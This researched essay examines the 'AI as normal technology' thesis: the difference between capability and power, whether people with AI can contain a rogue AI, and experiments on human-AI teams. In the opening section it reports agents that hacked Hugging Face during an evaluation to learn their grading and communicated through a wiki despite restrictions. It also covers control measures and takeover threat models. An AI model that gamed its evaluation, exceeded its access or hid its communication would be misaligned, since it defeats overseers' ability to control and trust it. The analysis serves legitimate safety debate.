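# Capability, power and the balance between rogue AI and humans equipped with AI

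## The essay, the book before it and the two arguments

On 15 April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of more than 15,000 words by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that artificial intelligence (AI) is a powerful but familiar technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, rather than a coming superintelligence that may escape human control. Much of their case for safety rests on a distinction between capability, which is what an AI system can do when given a task and the means to carry it out, and power, which is the ability to modify one's environment. In their view, AI could become enormously capable without people having to let it become powerful. They also argue that if an AI did turn on people, it would face people equipped with AI about as capable.

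### Basic terms, and what AI could do by late 2026

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts and nobody writes by hand. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. An AI agent is a language model inside software, called a scaffold, that lets it act. The scaffold stores notes for the model, connects it to tools such as a web browser, and returns the results, so the model can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one.

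Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act as its developer or user intends. A misaligned AI acts against that intent, and a rogue AI is a misaligned one that operates outside human control and resists being stopped. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run, so it can equip attackers as well as defenders. Its developer cannot recall it after release or watch what people do with it.

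By late 2026 agents could work on some tasks for very long stretches with little or no human help. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $916.92 in usage fees. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, objected that Google's "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long and that toy operating systems are a common student project. They still counted the run as further evidence that agents can keep making progress for long periods without getting stuck. Progress has been fastest where success is easy to check. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan describe a widening gap between such tasks and open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They report that when they had leading agents produce research papers, expert reviewers rejected them. Producing a whole paper is a demanding test, and the three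 plan to repeat it with newer models.

Agents had also begun to do things nobody had authorised. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recount how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions on doing so. When the essay came out in 2025, readers could still treat such behaviour as mostly hypothetical.

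### *AI Snake Oil*

Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor was a doctoral candidate at the same centre in 2025 and had earlier worked on AI at Facebook, according to the biographies in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The newsletter was previously called AI Snake Oil, as is their 2024 book. Much of the book criticises products marketed as able to predict people's behaviour, such as software for deciding whom to hire or jail. Chapter 5 is instead about the claim that advanced AI could end humanity, and both arguments about power and defence start there.

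*Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, a review in the newsletter Understanding AI, quotes the chapter at length. Narayanan and Kapoor write that humans are powerful "not primarily because of our brains but because of our technology". They say prehistoric people were only slightly better than animals at shaping their surroundings. In their view, AI is part of the technology that has made people powerful since then, and it will continue to make them more powerful as it improves. They conclude that there is no reason to expect an AI acting alone, or defying its creators, to be more capable than people with AI helping them.

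Hackers have long had automated tools that find bugs in software far faster than searching by hand, and the world has survived. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that defenders have the same tools. Developers and researchers test most critical software before its release, and a multibillion-dollar security industry does most of the work of building bug-finders, rather than hackers. On balance, they say, these tools have made software safer.

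This is a claim about human attackers. The review in *Understanding AI* adds, in the reviewer's own words, that people facing a rogue AI would probably have AI of their own for self-defence. This is a natural extension of what the book says, but the bug-finding case is not enough to support it. When a security team and hackers run similar software, each side's tools do what their owners want. If the attacker is itself an AI, the defenders need some assurance that their own systems, perhaps built by the same company with the same methods, do not have the same fault.

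### What the essay added

The legal scholar Paul Ohm reviewed the book and the later essays for Jotwell in June 2026, and found that chapter 5 contained early versions of the pair's main ideas, which the essays developed more fully. Ohm singled out two ideas, that AI will spread slowly and that safety laws aimed at a future superintelligence would be premature. Both are prominent in the essay, and the first is the subject of its opening part.

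That part distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, building products, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of electrification. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole plants around the production line, and the benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station. They see the same lag in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

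However, slow adoption alone does little for safety. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves pointed out in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. The same would be true of a rogue AI. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in AI as Normal Technology, they say that their economic case and their safety case hardly overlap, so a reader can accept either and reject the other. The slow uptake of AI in offices is therefore weak evidence about whether people could contain a hostile system.

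The essay's second and third parts contain the important additions for safety. The book discussed what makes humans powerful only loosely, but the essay defines power and places it between capability and loss of control, as the point at which people can intervene. It also addresses misalignment directly, calling catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. By this, Kapoor and Narayanan mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. They would put the main defences outside the AI system, in hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity, and they expect the measures that stop human misuse to work against a misaligned AI too. This connects the bug-finding argument to the rogue-AI case much more closely than the book did.

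### Two views of what AI is

Kapoor and Narayanan offer "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that present-day AI is a tool, and that thinking of it as a humanlike mind explains little about its effects on society. The prediction is that those effects will take decades to unfold, while people and organisations keep control and supervising AI becomes a growing share of human work. The prescription is to govern AI much as societies have governed other general-purpose technologies, and to prioritise resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over drastic restrictions on who may build or own AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, and in the AI as Normal Technology guide they say that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They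 leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission for an argument about power.

The superintelligence view starts from the possibility that AI will surpass humans by so much that everything depends on the AI's goals. Its best-known early statement is *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2012, Bostrom had argued that almost any final goal would give a capable enough agent reasons to gather resources and keep itself running, because both are useful for nearly everything else. An AI could therefore endanger people without hating them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the view most forcefully in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?* summarises their case that AI will have its own drives and goals, that it will probably pursue ends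 nobody intended, and that a machine superintelligence would have both a motive and the means to kill everyone. People who hold this view doubt that anyone could keep such a system from gaining power, so they see alignment or not building it as the best hopes. Kapoor and Narayanan are hopeful about limiting power and doubt that alignment can be relied on for safety.

The two camps disagree less about the near future than this suggests. Two weeks before the essay appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo and others released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Later in 2025, members of both groups wrote a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*. They agreed that AI will behave mostly as a normal, tool-like technology until strong artificial general intelligence arrives, if it ever does. They disagree about what would happen after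 that. Artificial general intelligence means, roughly, AI that can do any mental work a person can.

Kapoor and Narayanan have not been entirely consistent about self-improving AI. The AI as Normal Technology guide says that their reasoning holds even if AI learns to improve itself, since many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system and can't be removed by redesigning it. A footnote to the same guide concedes that the whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if this kind of self-improvement succeeds. By July 2026 this condition was part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity comes, and gave recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, as the example. Yudkowsky and Soares are worried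 about just such systems. If the framework stops applying once those systems exist, it implies only that their worry is premature and does not answer it.

### The two arguments and the two challenges

In a note to readers, Kapoor and Narayanan say that the essay states a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and that it doesn't try to answer counterarguments point by point. It describes what they regard as the median outcome but doesn't assign it a probability. They have since filled some of the gaps, notably with the 13,000-word essay of September 2026 on loss-of-control incidents. They have also been turning the framework into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027. The framework has already attracted public interest, and in October 2026 The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast, ran an episode with Narayanan titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

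That title is a fair summary of the first argument. How much an AI system can change in the world depends on its access, resources and authority as well as its capability. Narayanan said on another podcast, in remarks that appear in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), that power is a property of both the system and its environment, and that people control the environment. People can therefore let capability grow and still keep power for themselves.

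The argument about defenders assumes that this control has failed and some AI has gone rogue. The rogue AI would face people who have AI of similar capability, and probably far more of it, as well as the computers, money and institutions they already hold. It should lose unless it is far more capable than the defenders' AI or their AI proves unreliable.

People who expect an AI takeover, in which one or more AI systems seize control from humans, dispute both arguments. They say a sufficiently capable system could get power nobody meant to give it, by breaking into computers or manipulating people, or could behave well until people trusted it with power and then turn against them. They also doubt that the defenders' AI would be good enough, or that it would be on the defenders' side.

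Gradual disempowerment is a different challenge because it needs no rogue AI. Humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, and at each step somebody has a sensible reason to hand over a little more. Defences against a hostile AI are of little use here. The argument from capability and power helps only slightly more, because it shows that people can withhold power from AI but not that they will want to.

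## What capability and power mean, and the argument that separates them

The case for containing a very capable AI depends on what "power" means. Kapoor and Narayanan define it as "the ability to modify one's environment" and propose using it in place of intelligence. Writing about superintelligence often ranks species on a single scale of intelligence, with AI eventually far above humans. Kapoor and Narayanan object that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone measure them on one scale. They also think intelligence is the wrong thing to measure, because what matters about AI is how much it can change in the world.

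### Technology, not biology

Kapoor and Narayanan draw their evidence from human history, as they did in their 2024 book. In the essay, they add that modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, so better knowledge, tools and technology must explain why people can now alter the planet and its climate. By that standard, they say, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

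This comparison varies the technology while holding the brain roughly constant, so it shows that a human brain alone does not make anyone powerful, but not what happens when the brain varies. Other animals lived beside humans the whole time, with the same metals in the ground, and none of them learned to work metal. AI systems differ from people in the factor that the comparison holds constant. History therefore supports the claim that intelligence is not enough for power, but not the stronger claim that intelligence is not what matters.

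The analogy with prehistoric humans has another gap. An AI trained on the written record lacks tools, but it starts with much of the knowledge that separates modern people from their ancestors. Kapoor and Narayanan list knowledge among the things that made people powerful, so the AI already has some of the source of human power before anyone connects it to anything.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguished capability from power more clearly in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025. They define capability as "the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly", which is a property of the AI system itself. Power depends on how people design the environment in which the system operates. Their example is a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It begins with proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels,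 which are capabilities, and then moves on to acting on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a system can do these later things only if people have put it in an environment that allows them.

### From capability to loss of control

A diagram in the essay shows the worry about AI in two steps. Rising capability gives AI systems more and more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect capability to stop rising, so they see these two steps as the only places to intervene.

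People who hold the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can block the first step, so they focus on the second, through alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan think people can block the first step, and they focus on that instead.

Kapoor and Narayanan distrust alignment mainly because harm often depends on context that a model lacks. A marketing department and a gang of thieves can ask for the same persuasive email, and only the thieves' own software reveals what the email is for. This is a good argument about misuse, but it applies much less to a system with bad goals of its own, because no outsider is hiding a purpose from it. Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly relaxed about such systems, and treat an AI that deceives its testers as an engineering problem.

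For the first step, Kapoor and Narayanan borrow from older fields. The principle of least privilege, from computer security, gives each person or program only the access its task requires. Designers can make a system's actions reversible. Auditors can check how well it meets its stated goals before release and periodically afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend monitoring, fail-safes that return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set threshold.

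Some of these measures apply to the second step rather than the first. Least privilege keeps power from a system, but a circuit breaker is useful only once the system has power. Their nuclear reactor example also concerns the second step. Automated tools handle the parts that need superhuman speed while people control the plant as a whole, so the tools can modify their environment without anyone losing control. So there are ways to break the second step without aligning the AI. The two camps disagree more about whether any restraint outside a very capable system would hold than about which step to work on.

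### The argument in five premises

Kapoor and Narayanan never set out their reasoning in numbered form. The following is a reconstruction from the essay and the May 2025 piece.

1. The harm an AI can do depends on its power, not on its intelligence.
2. Capability gives an AI power only through access to tools, resources and permissions.
3. People control that access.
4. People extend access only as a system shows that it is reliable.
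5. People using AI are no less capable than AI acting alone.

The conclusion is that AI can become enormously capable without people losing control of it.

The first premise restates the essay's claim that power, not intelligence, is the property that matters. The second and third come from AI Snake Oil, which argues that the environment determines how capability turns into power and that "humans have agency over this design". The fourth comes from the essay's section on misalignment, where Kapoor and Narayanan write that an AI would have to perform reliably where less is at stake "long before a system would be granted access to consequential decisions". Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and it would never be given access to anything important.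 The fifth comes from their claim that there is no useful sense in which AI is "more intelligent than people acting ...".

The first three premises, if true, show only that people can keep power from a capable AI. The fourth is meant to show that they will. It is a prediction about how organisations behave, and a reader could accept everything else and still doubt it.

The third premise depends on the fifth. Controlling access means writing the rules, noticing when a system breaks them and keeping it from persuading people to waive them. People far less able than the system would do all of this badly. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise call the control problem "much more tractable" if AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people with AI to assist them, and add that it would help further if worries about superhuman persuasion proved unfounded.

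The AI Snake Oil piece says that "we can choose to ensure that AI remains a tool", however capable it becomes. The essay describes the task as preventing capable systems "from acquiring power that is significant enough to pose catastrophic risks". A system can acquire things that nobody gave it, so this wording allows for theft as well as delegation. Saying that AI has no power unless humans delegate it would therefore overstate the claim. One AI breaking into one computer would disprove that summary, but to disprove the actual claim, a critic would have to show that people could not have prevented the break-in, or that such break-ins can add up to catastrophic power.

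### Intelligence, resources, access and authority

Intelligence is easy to confuse with power because a well-known definition nearly equates them. In 2007, the researchers Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg proposed that general intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" (Todd, *Do we already have AGI?*). When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a similar definition in conversation, the other person asked whether Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) concedes that the definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

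The phrase "a wide range of environments" makes it possible to separate intelligence from power. Intelligence in this sense is how well an agent would do across many situations, while power is what it can do in the situation it is in. Stalin was immensely powerful as ruler of the Soviet Union but would have had little power as a stranger in a foreign town. Similarly, when engineers copy an AI system to a different computer, the copy is as intelligent as the original but may not be as powerful.

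Resources are things such as money, computers and materials. Thomas Hobbes came close to equating them with power, which he defined as a person's "present means" to some future good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) contrasts this with an objection from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that power is a relation rather than something people possess. Money, for example, is only useful if other people are willing to sell.

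Access is the ability to reach and use something, such as a network, a password or a person who will listen. The philosopher Marilyn Frye, writing about men's power over women, wrote that "total power is unconditional access; total powerlessness is being unconditionally accessible". An AI is close to powerless by this standard as long as its developers really can inspect, pause and retrain it whenever they like.

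Authority is a right to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one account in which it is a normative power to issue directives and so impose duties on others. A burglar has power in someone else's house without authority, and a king in exile may keep his authority after losing power. Authority can also exist in practice without being rightful. The encyclopedia's entry *Political Legitimacy* describes de facto authorities, which claim a right to rule and get their way because enough people go along with it. Most of what an AI could gain from authority would come from people going along with it, whether or not it had any right to decide.

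### Power to and power over

Philosophers and political scientists have long disagreed about what power is. Some define it as an ability to do things ("power to"), and others as getting people to do what one wants ("power over"). The political scientist Robert Dahl said that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability of carrying out one's will "despite resistance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some theorists treat power over as one kind of power to, namely the capacity to impose one's will, while others treat the two as separate concepts.

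The ability to modify one's environment is a definition of "power to". It also covers "power over", since other people are part of anyone's environment, but it doesn't distinguish the two, and the argument needs that distinction. Kapoor and Narayanan's history is mostly about "power to", with better tools letting people do more to the natural world. Loss of control is about "power over". An AI that runs a chemical plant superbly has great power to make chemicals, but it has hardly any power over its operators if they can switch it off at any moment. The AI to fear is one that gets its way when people try to stop it, which is almost exactly what Weber described. The political theorist Steven Lukes once rejected the "power to" definition because it hides conflict between people. He later accepted it, but his objection applies well to a diagram that ends with humans losing control.

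The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, measures power over people by its degree (how strongly it affects someone), its scope (how much of their life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). Tiny effects on many people can add up to great power. For example, someone who could sway every voter by a fraction of a per cent might decide an election in which voters are evenly divided.

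Lazar also asks when a computer system has power itself and when it is only an instrument of its owner's power. Under his test, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could have acted otherwise and is not under another agent's effective control. A does not need to be conscious. Lazar regards chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is simply a tool. However, their power in an ordinary conversation is usually small, and Kapoor and Narayanan are concerned with power on a catastrophic scale.

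### Four test cases

A chess engine can beat any human player, but all it can change is the move shown on a screen. It is highly capable and has almost no power, as the first two premises would lead one to expect. A player who copies every suggestion gives the engine complete control of the game, but the scope of that control, in Lazar's sense, is limited to the chessboard.

A trading program with a bank account is the opposite case. It may follow a few crude rules, yet it can spend its owner's money in seconds and disturb a market that thousands of other people use. Kapoor and Narayanan mention the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part and after which regulators introduced new circuit breakers. The definition fits this case too, since the program has real power and little intelligence. People can give power to a mediocre system, so the diagram's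 first step is not the only route to power. The definition doesn't settle whose power it is. By Lazar's test, a program that applies fixed rules is its owner's instrument, but one that has learned its own strategy and trades too fast for anyone to supervise may hold the power itself.

A prison can take away a brilliant prisoner's tools, money and freedom of movement without making the prisoner any less intelligent. This is the arrangement Kapoor and Narayanan have in mind for AI, and it shows that someone can lose power without losing capability. But suppose the prisoner could talk a guard into opening the door and has never tried. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lukes wrote that power is "a potentiality that may never be actualized". If that is right, the prisoner already has the power to leave, though an inspector could not discover it by reading the prison's rules.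 A less capable prisoner in an identical cell would not have it. The claim in the May 2025 piece that power is only a matter of how people design the environment therefore can't be right. On the Berkman Klein podcast, Narayanan described power as a property of both the system and its environment, which fits this case better.

The adviser whose advice is always followed is the hardest of the four. The adviser has no budget and no right to decide anything, and needs permission only to send memos. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their theory, real authority depends on who has the information. How much of it a subordinate has depends partly on overload and the urgency of decisions, and as it grows, the subordinate shows more initiative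 and the superior loses control. A manager who has many urgent decisions to make and is advised by an AI that has read all the files would fit the theory well.

Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a person who must approve every action of an AI tends to become a "rubber stamp". They present this as a weakness in one method of oversight, but it is also a difficulty for their definition. If changing the world through someone else's actions counts as power, and it surely should, then the adviser gained power without anybody deciding to grant it. The manager approved one sensible memo at a time, and a list of the system's permissions would show only a harmless program that produces text. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which treats AI as a centre of power alongside states, companies and people, places AI's most obvious power today in this kind of influence over what people take to be fact and how they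 interpret it.

The cases of the prisoner and the adviser suggest that the definition of power should also include what a system could obtain by using its skills and what it achieves through people who trust it. These kinds of power are harder to detect from outside, and people need to detect a system's power in order to ration it.

### Supersized machines

Kapoor and Narayanan say that avoiding the words "intelligence" and "superintelligence" makes things much clearer. The blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues disagree in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. They say that dropping the words obscures the question, and their favourite response to the idea is a parody.

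*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 1 April 2017) gives seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it might refer to height, volume, weight or perhaps the logarithm of girth times the square of height, and any machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. Alexander and colleagues add other examples, such as a snake forty feet long and six inches wide, but point out that a jumbo jet is larger than a human and that everyone should say so with confidence.

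They think about intelligence in the same way. Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein. Nobody could predict much about Mozart or the shrew without knowing about that difference in intelligence. If the world had only ever contained tree shrews and Mozart was due in a few years, the shrews would need a word for intelligence to describe how he would differ from them.

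This argument successfully answers the claim that intelligence is too ill-defined to compare. A quantity that is vague in close cases can still be clear in extreme ones, and the superintelligence view is about an extreme case. But the argument does not refute the first premise. A jumbo jet is larger than a person, but whether it hurts anyone depends on where it goes and who is flying it. Likewise, someone can accept that AI will be far more intelligent than people and consistently hold that the harm will depend on its power.

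Much of the disagreement is over wording. Kapoor and Narayanan replace "intelligence" with "capability", but the whole worry stays the same if "vastly more intelligent" becomes "vastly more capable". Alexander and colleagues partly concede this, saying they are not sure how much of a crux the matter is, because Kapoor and Narayanan's essay ends up discussing dangerously capable AI anyway.

The tree shrew example does raise a problem further down the list, because no amount of access would let a shrew run a bank or write an opera. What a system can do with its access depends on its intelligence, so a small permission could let a very capable system do much more than a less capable one. If intelligence is one of the main sources of power, the first premise can be true and still offer little comfort.

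Another of the mock proofs, which Garfinkel and colleagues published eight years before the essay, has the same form as the fifth premise. It states that no machine could be larger than that same machine and a human together. This is trivially true because sizes add, but abilities don't always add. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in chess a human partner "can hardly do better than simply deferring" to the machine. A human who always defers will match the AI but won't control anything. The fifth premise supports human control only if people contribute something that lets them judge and overrule the AI, and whether they do is a factual question that a definition can't settle.

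### Can capability be a means of getting access?

On a weak reading, the second premise is that an AI needs some sort of access, whether granted or taken, before it can do anything, which is true but nearly trivial. On a strong reading, it needs access that people have chosen to give it. The argument requires either the strong reading or a version of the third premise in which people control access even when a system is trying to get more.

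However, getting access is itself a task. An agent can be good or bad at guessing a password, finding a flaw in a program, earning money or persuading an administrator to make an exception. If capability is the capacity to solve tasks, it includes the capacity to solve these. The line between what belongs to the system and what belongs to its environment starts to blur, because the system can change its environment in ways that give it more power. A little access could lead to more, as it did for the OpenAI agents that got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face.

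Patel gives a reason to expect this effect to be weak. Games such as Diplomacy and Go reward clever strategy and little else, but Patel argues that power in the real world comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to make many people cooperate. Training a model to write excellent code does not obviously give it either. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine, yet he died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave.

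Patel does not treat this as a guarantee. The skills and drives that make a politician powerful could exist in a digital mind too. Britain also built an empire partly because it had many people like Trevithick, even though he gained nothing from it. Patel expects the pressure to come from automated firms that outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than from one AI that outthinks the world.

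An AI with no connection to anything would be safe but useless, so every AI that people run has some access, even if only to someone who reads its output. The third premise therefore has to mean that people's locks, rules and judgement are good enough against a system of that capability, not that people hold a switch the AI has no way to reach. These safeguards must improve as the system does, and whether people can keep up depends largely on how much their own AI helps them.

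## Whether people using AI can match an AI acting alone

Kapoor and Narayanan claim that AI is no more intelligent than people acting with its help, because people can use tools and absorb other intelligences. Someone with a better AI can do whatever that AI can do, just as someone with a better calculator can do harder sums. If this is right, AI can't surpass people, because every improvement in AI also improves what people can do.

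Tool use no longer sets humans apart, though. AI agents search the web, run programs and hand parts of a job to other agents. The relevant comparison is between an AI with all its tools and a person with the same AI and tools, so any difference between them depends on what the person contributes.

### Matching the AI, adding to it and staying in charge

The claim could mean that a person with an AI does at least as well as the AI alone, or that the pair does better because the person adds something. It could also mean that the person stays in charge, which requires noticing when the AI is wrong and overruling it.

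Someone who always defers to the AI will perform as well as it does but, as in chess, will contribute nothing and have no control. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument depends on people staying in charge.

If every gain in AI counts as a gain for "people acting with AI", no AI system, however capable, could be a counterexample to the claim that people using AI can match an AI acting alone. But then we couldn't use the claim to predict what would happen if the system and the people had different goals.

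Katja Grace made a more modest version of the claim in 2022, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Grace says that "human level" is a moving target because people keep getting better tools. An AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who had image generators. Grace argues that if the gap between agents and people with tools is small, AI systems will gain power more slowly and people will find it easier to prevent a loss of control, but doesn't claim that people with tools will be better than agents.

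Grace also lists three advantages that an agent could keep over a person with tools:

- Some abilities may have no tool version, if training for them always produces an agent.
- An agent knows the final goal at every step, while a tool that does one part of a job does not.
- Using an ability of one's own is smoother than using a tool. People who are good at mental arithmetic use it all the time, while others often don't bother to get out a calculator.

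Grace expects the smoother interface to matter mainly for brief, fast and unimportant tasks, since anyone making a large financial decision will bother to find a calculator. This was reasonable in 2022, but long-running agents have since made the interface a problem for some of the biggest tasks too. When a team of agents works for hours on a large program, somebody has to read and understand the result, which can take longer than the agents' work did.

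### Chess, and how much room there is above human skill

Kapoor and Narayanan treat chess as an exception and attribute it to speed. An engine can examine far more positions than a person, but they think few real jobs require fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. They therefore expect AI to "blow past human performance" in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks.

The history of chess is only partly reassuring. For a while, people could add something to machines that already beat them. The former world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and from 1998 he promoted the idea of freestyle chess, in which players may use any computer help they like. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a freestyle tournament that included grandmasters with engines. The amateurs seem to have won because they managed their engines better, rather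 than because they were better at chess.

In 2005, there was good evidence from chess that people with AI beat AI alone, but it was out of date within a decade. By one estimate, the human partner stopped being useful around 2013, though Kasparov was still defending human-machine teams in 2017. The engines have kept improving since.

Speed also doesn't explain some of AI's largest leads. Biologists had worked for decades on predicting the shapes of proteins, but accuracy was stuck at around 40% until Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, before one of them proved it with an AI in November 2026.

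Kapoor and Narayanan think that in many other areas people are already close to the best possible performance. The remaining error is irreducible because it comes from randomness in the task itself. For example, nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, so no AI will ever be much better at it than a child.

Grace calls the same idea "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none, because good players already never lose. Fork design has little, because most of a fork's value comes from having prongs and a handle. Chaos limits how far ahead anybody can predict the weather. Grace still guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, and competition seems to be one likely place for it. A small advantage can bring a large gain there, as when a slightly better lawyer wins the whole case. Containing a hostile AI would be a competition, so a small lead could matter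 a great deal.

### Experiments on human-AI teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the results came from tasks in which participants chose from a fixed set of options, and a person nearly always made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice.

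The three researchers express results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. This measure lets them combine a study of diagnostic accuracy with one of essay quality. A value of 0.5 means that one group scored half a standard deviation better, which would put its average member ahead of about 69% of the other group if scores follow a bell curve.

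Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). This time AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction. They screened 15,495 records and kept 420 papers. The results were much the same, although the two analyses share almost no studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the studies | Mostly not generative | Generative |
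| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for that second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

AI clearly helps people, but in the 2024 analysis, pairs of a person and an AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The outcome depended heavily on which member was better. Where people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of -0.54. The second result is the relevant one for the superintelligence view, which is about a future in which AI is better at nearly everything.

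Participants could have matched the AI by always following its recommendations, but they didn't. Two experiments in the 2024 analysis help to explain why. Both used an AI that was right 73% of the time. In one, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow its recommendations every time. In the other, participants classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, well above what either scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI.

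A little arithmetic shows why this becomes harder as AI improves. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, and that the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. A person overrules it in a share *f* of cases, and the AI really was wrong in a share *w* of those. The pair's accuracy is then

*a* + *f*(2*w* − 1).

Overruling the AI helps only if *w* is above one half, meaning that the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrules. With the hotel reviews, participants would get the observed 69% if they overruled the AI in 20% of cases and were right to do so in 40% of those. If the AI is wrong 27% of the time, they have a fair chance of doing better, because they only need to find cases where it errs about twice as often as usual. If it is wrong 1% of the time, they need to find cases where it errs fifty times as often as usual. A person who can't do that will lower the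 pair's accuracy by overruling the AI, and will be tempted to stop doing so.

People also sometimes trust AI too much and sometimes too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Other people ignored the AI when it was right. The recruiters' result is the most worrying for human control, because a better AI made people less careful.

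These findings have limits. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis compare people using AI with the better of the person or the AI alone, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The results also vary widely between studies. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers in English, and since peer review is slow, many of the studies must have used AI much weaker than the models of late 2026. They hand-checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. The larger loss in the 2026 analysis makes it less likely that this was because people were learning to work with AI better.

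The most promising results come from changing how people and AI work together. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance.

Another approach is to combine independent opinions. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes simulations that combined existing diagnoses by medical professionals and five leading AI models for more than 2,100 short medical case studies. Groups containing both people and AI were the most accurate, especially on complex, open-ended cases, probably because people and AI make different mistakes and pooling their answers partly cancels them out.

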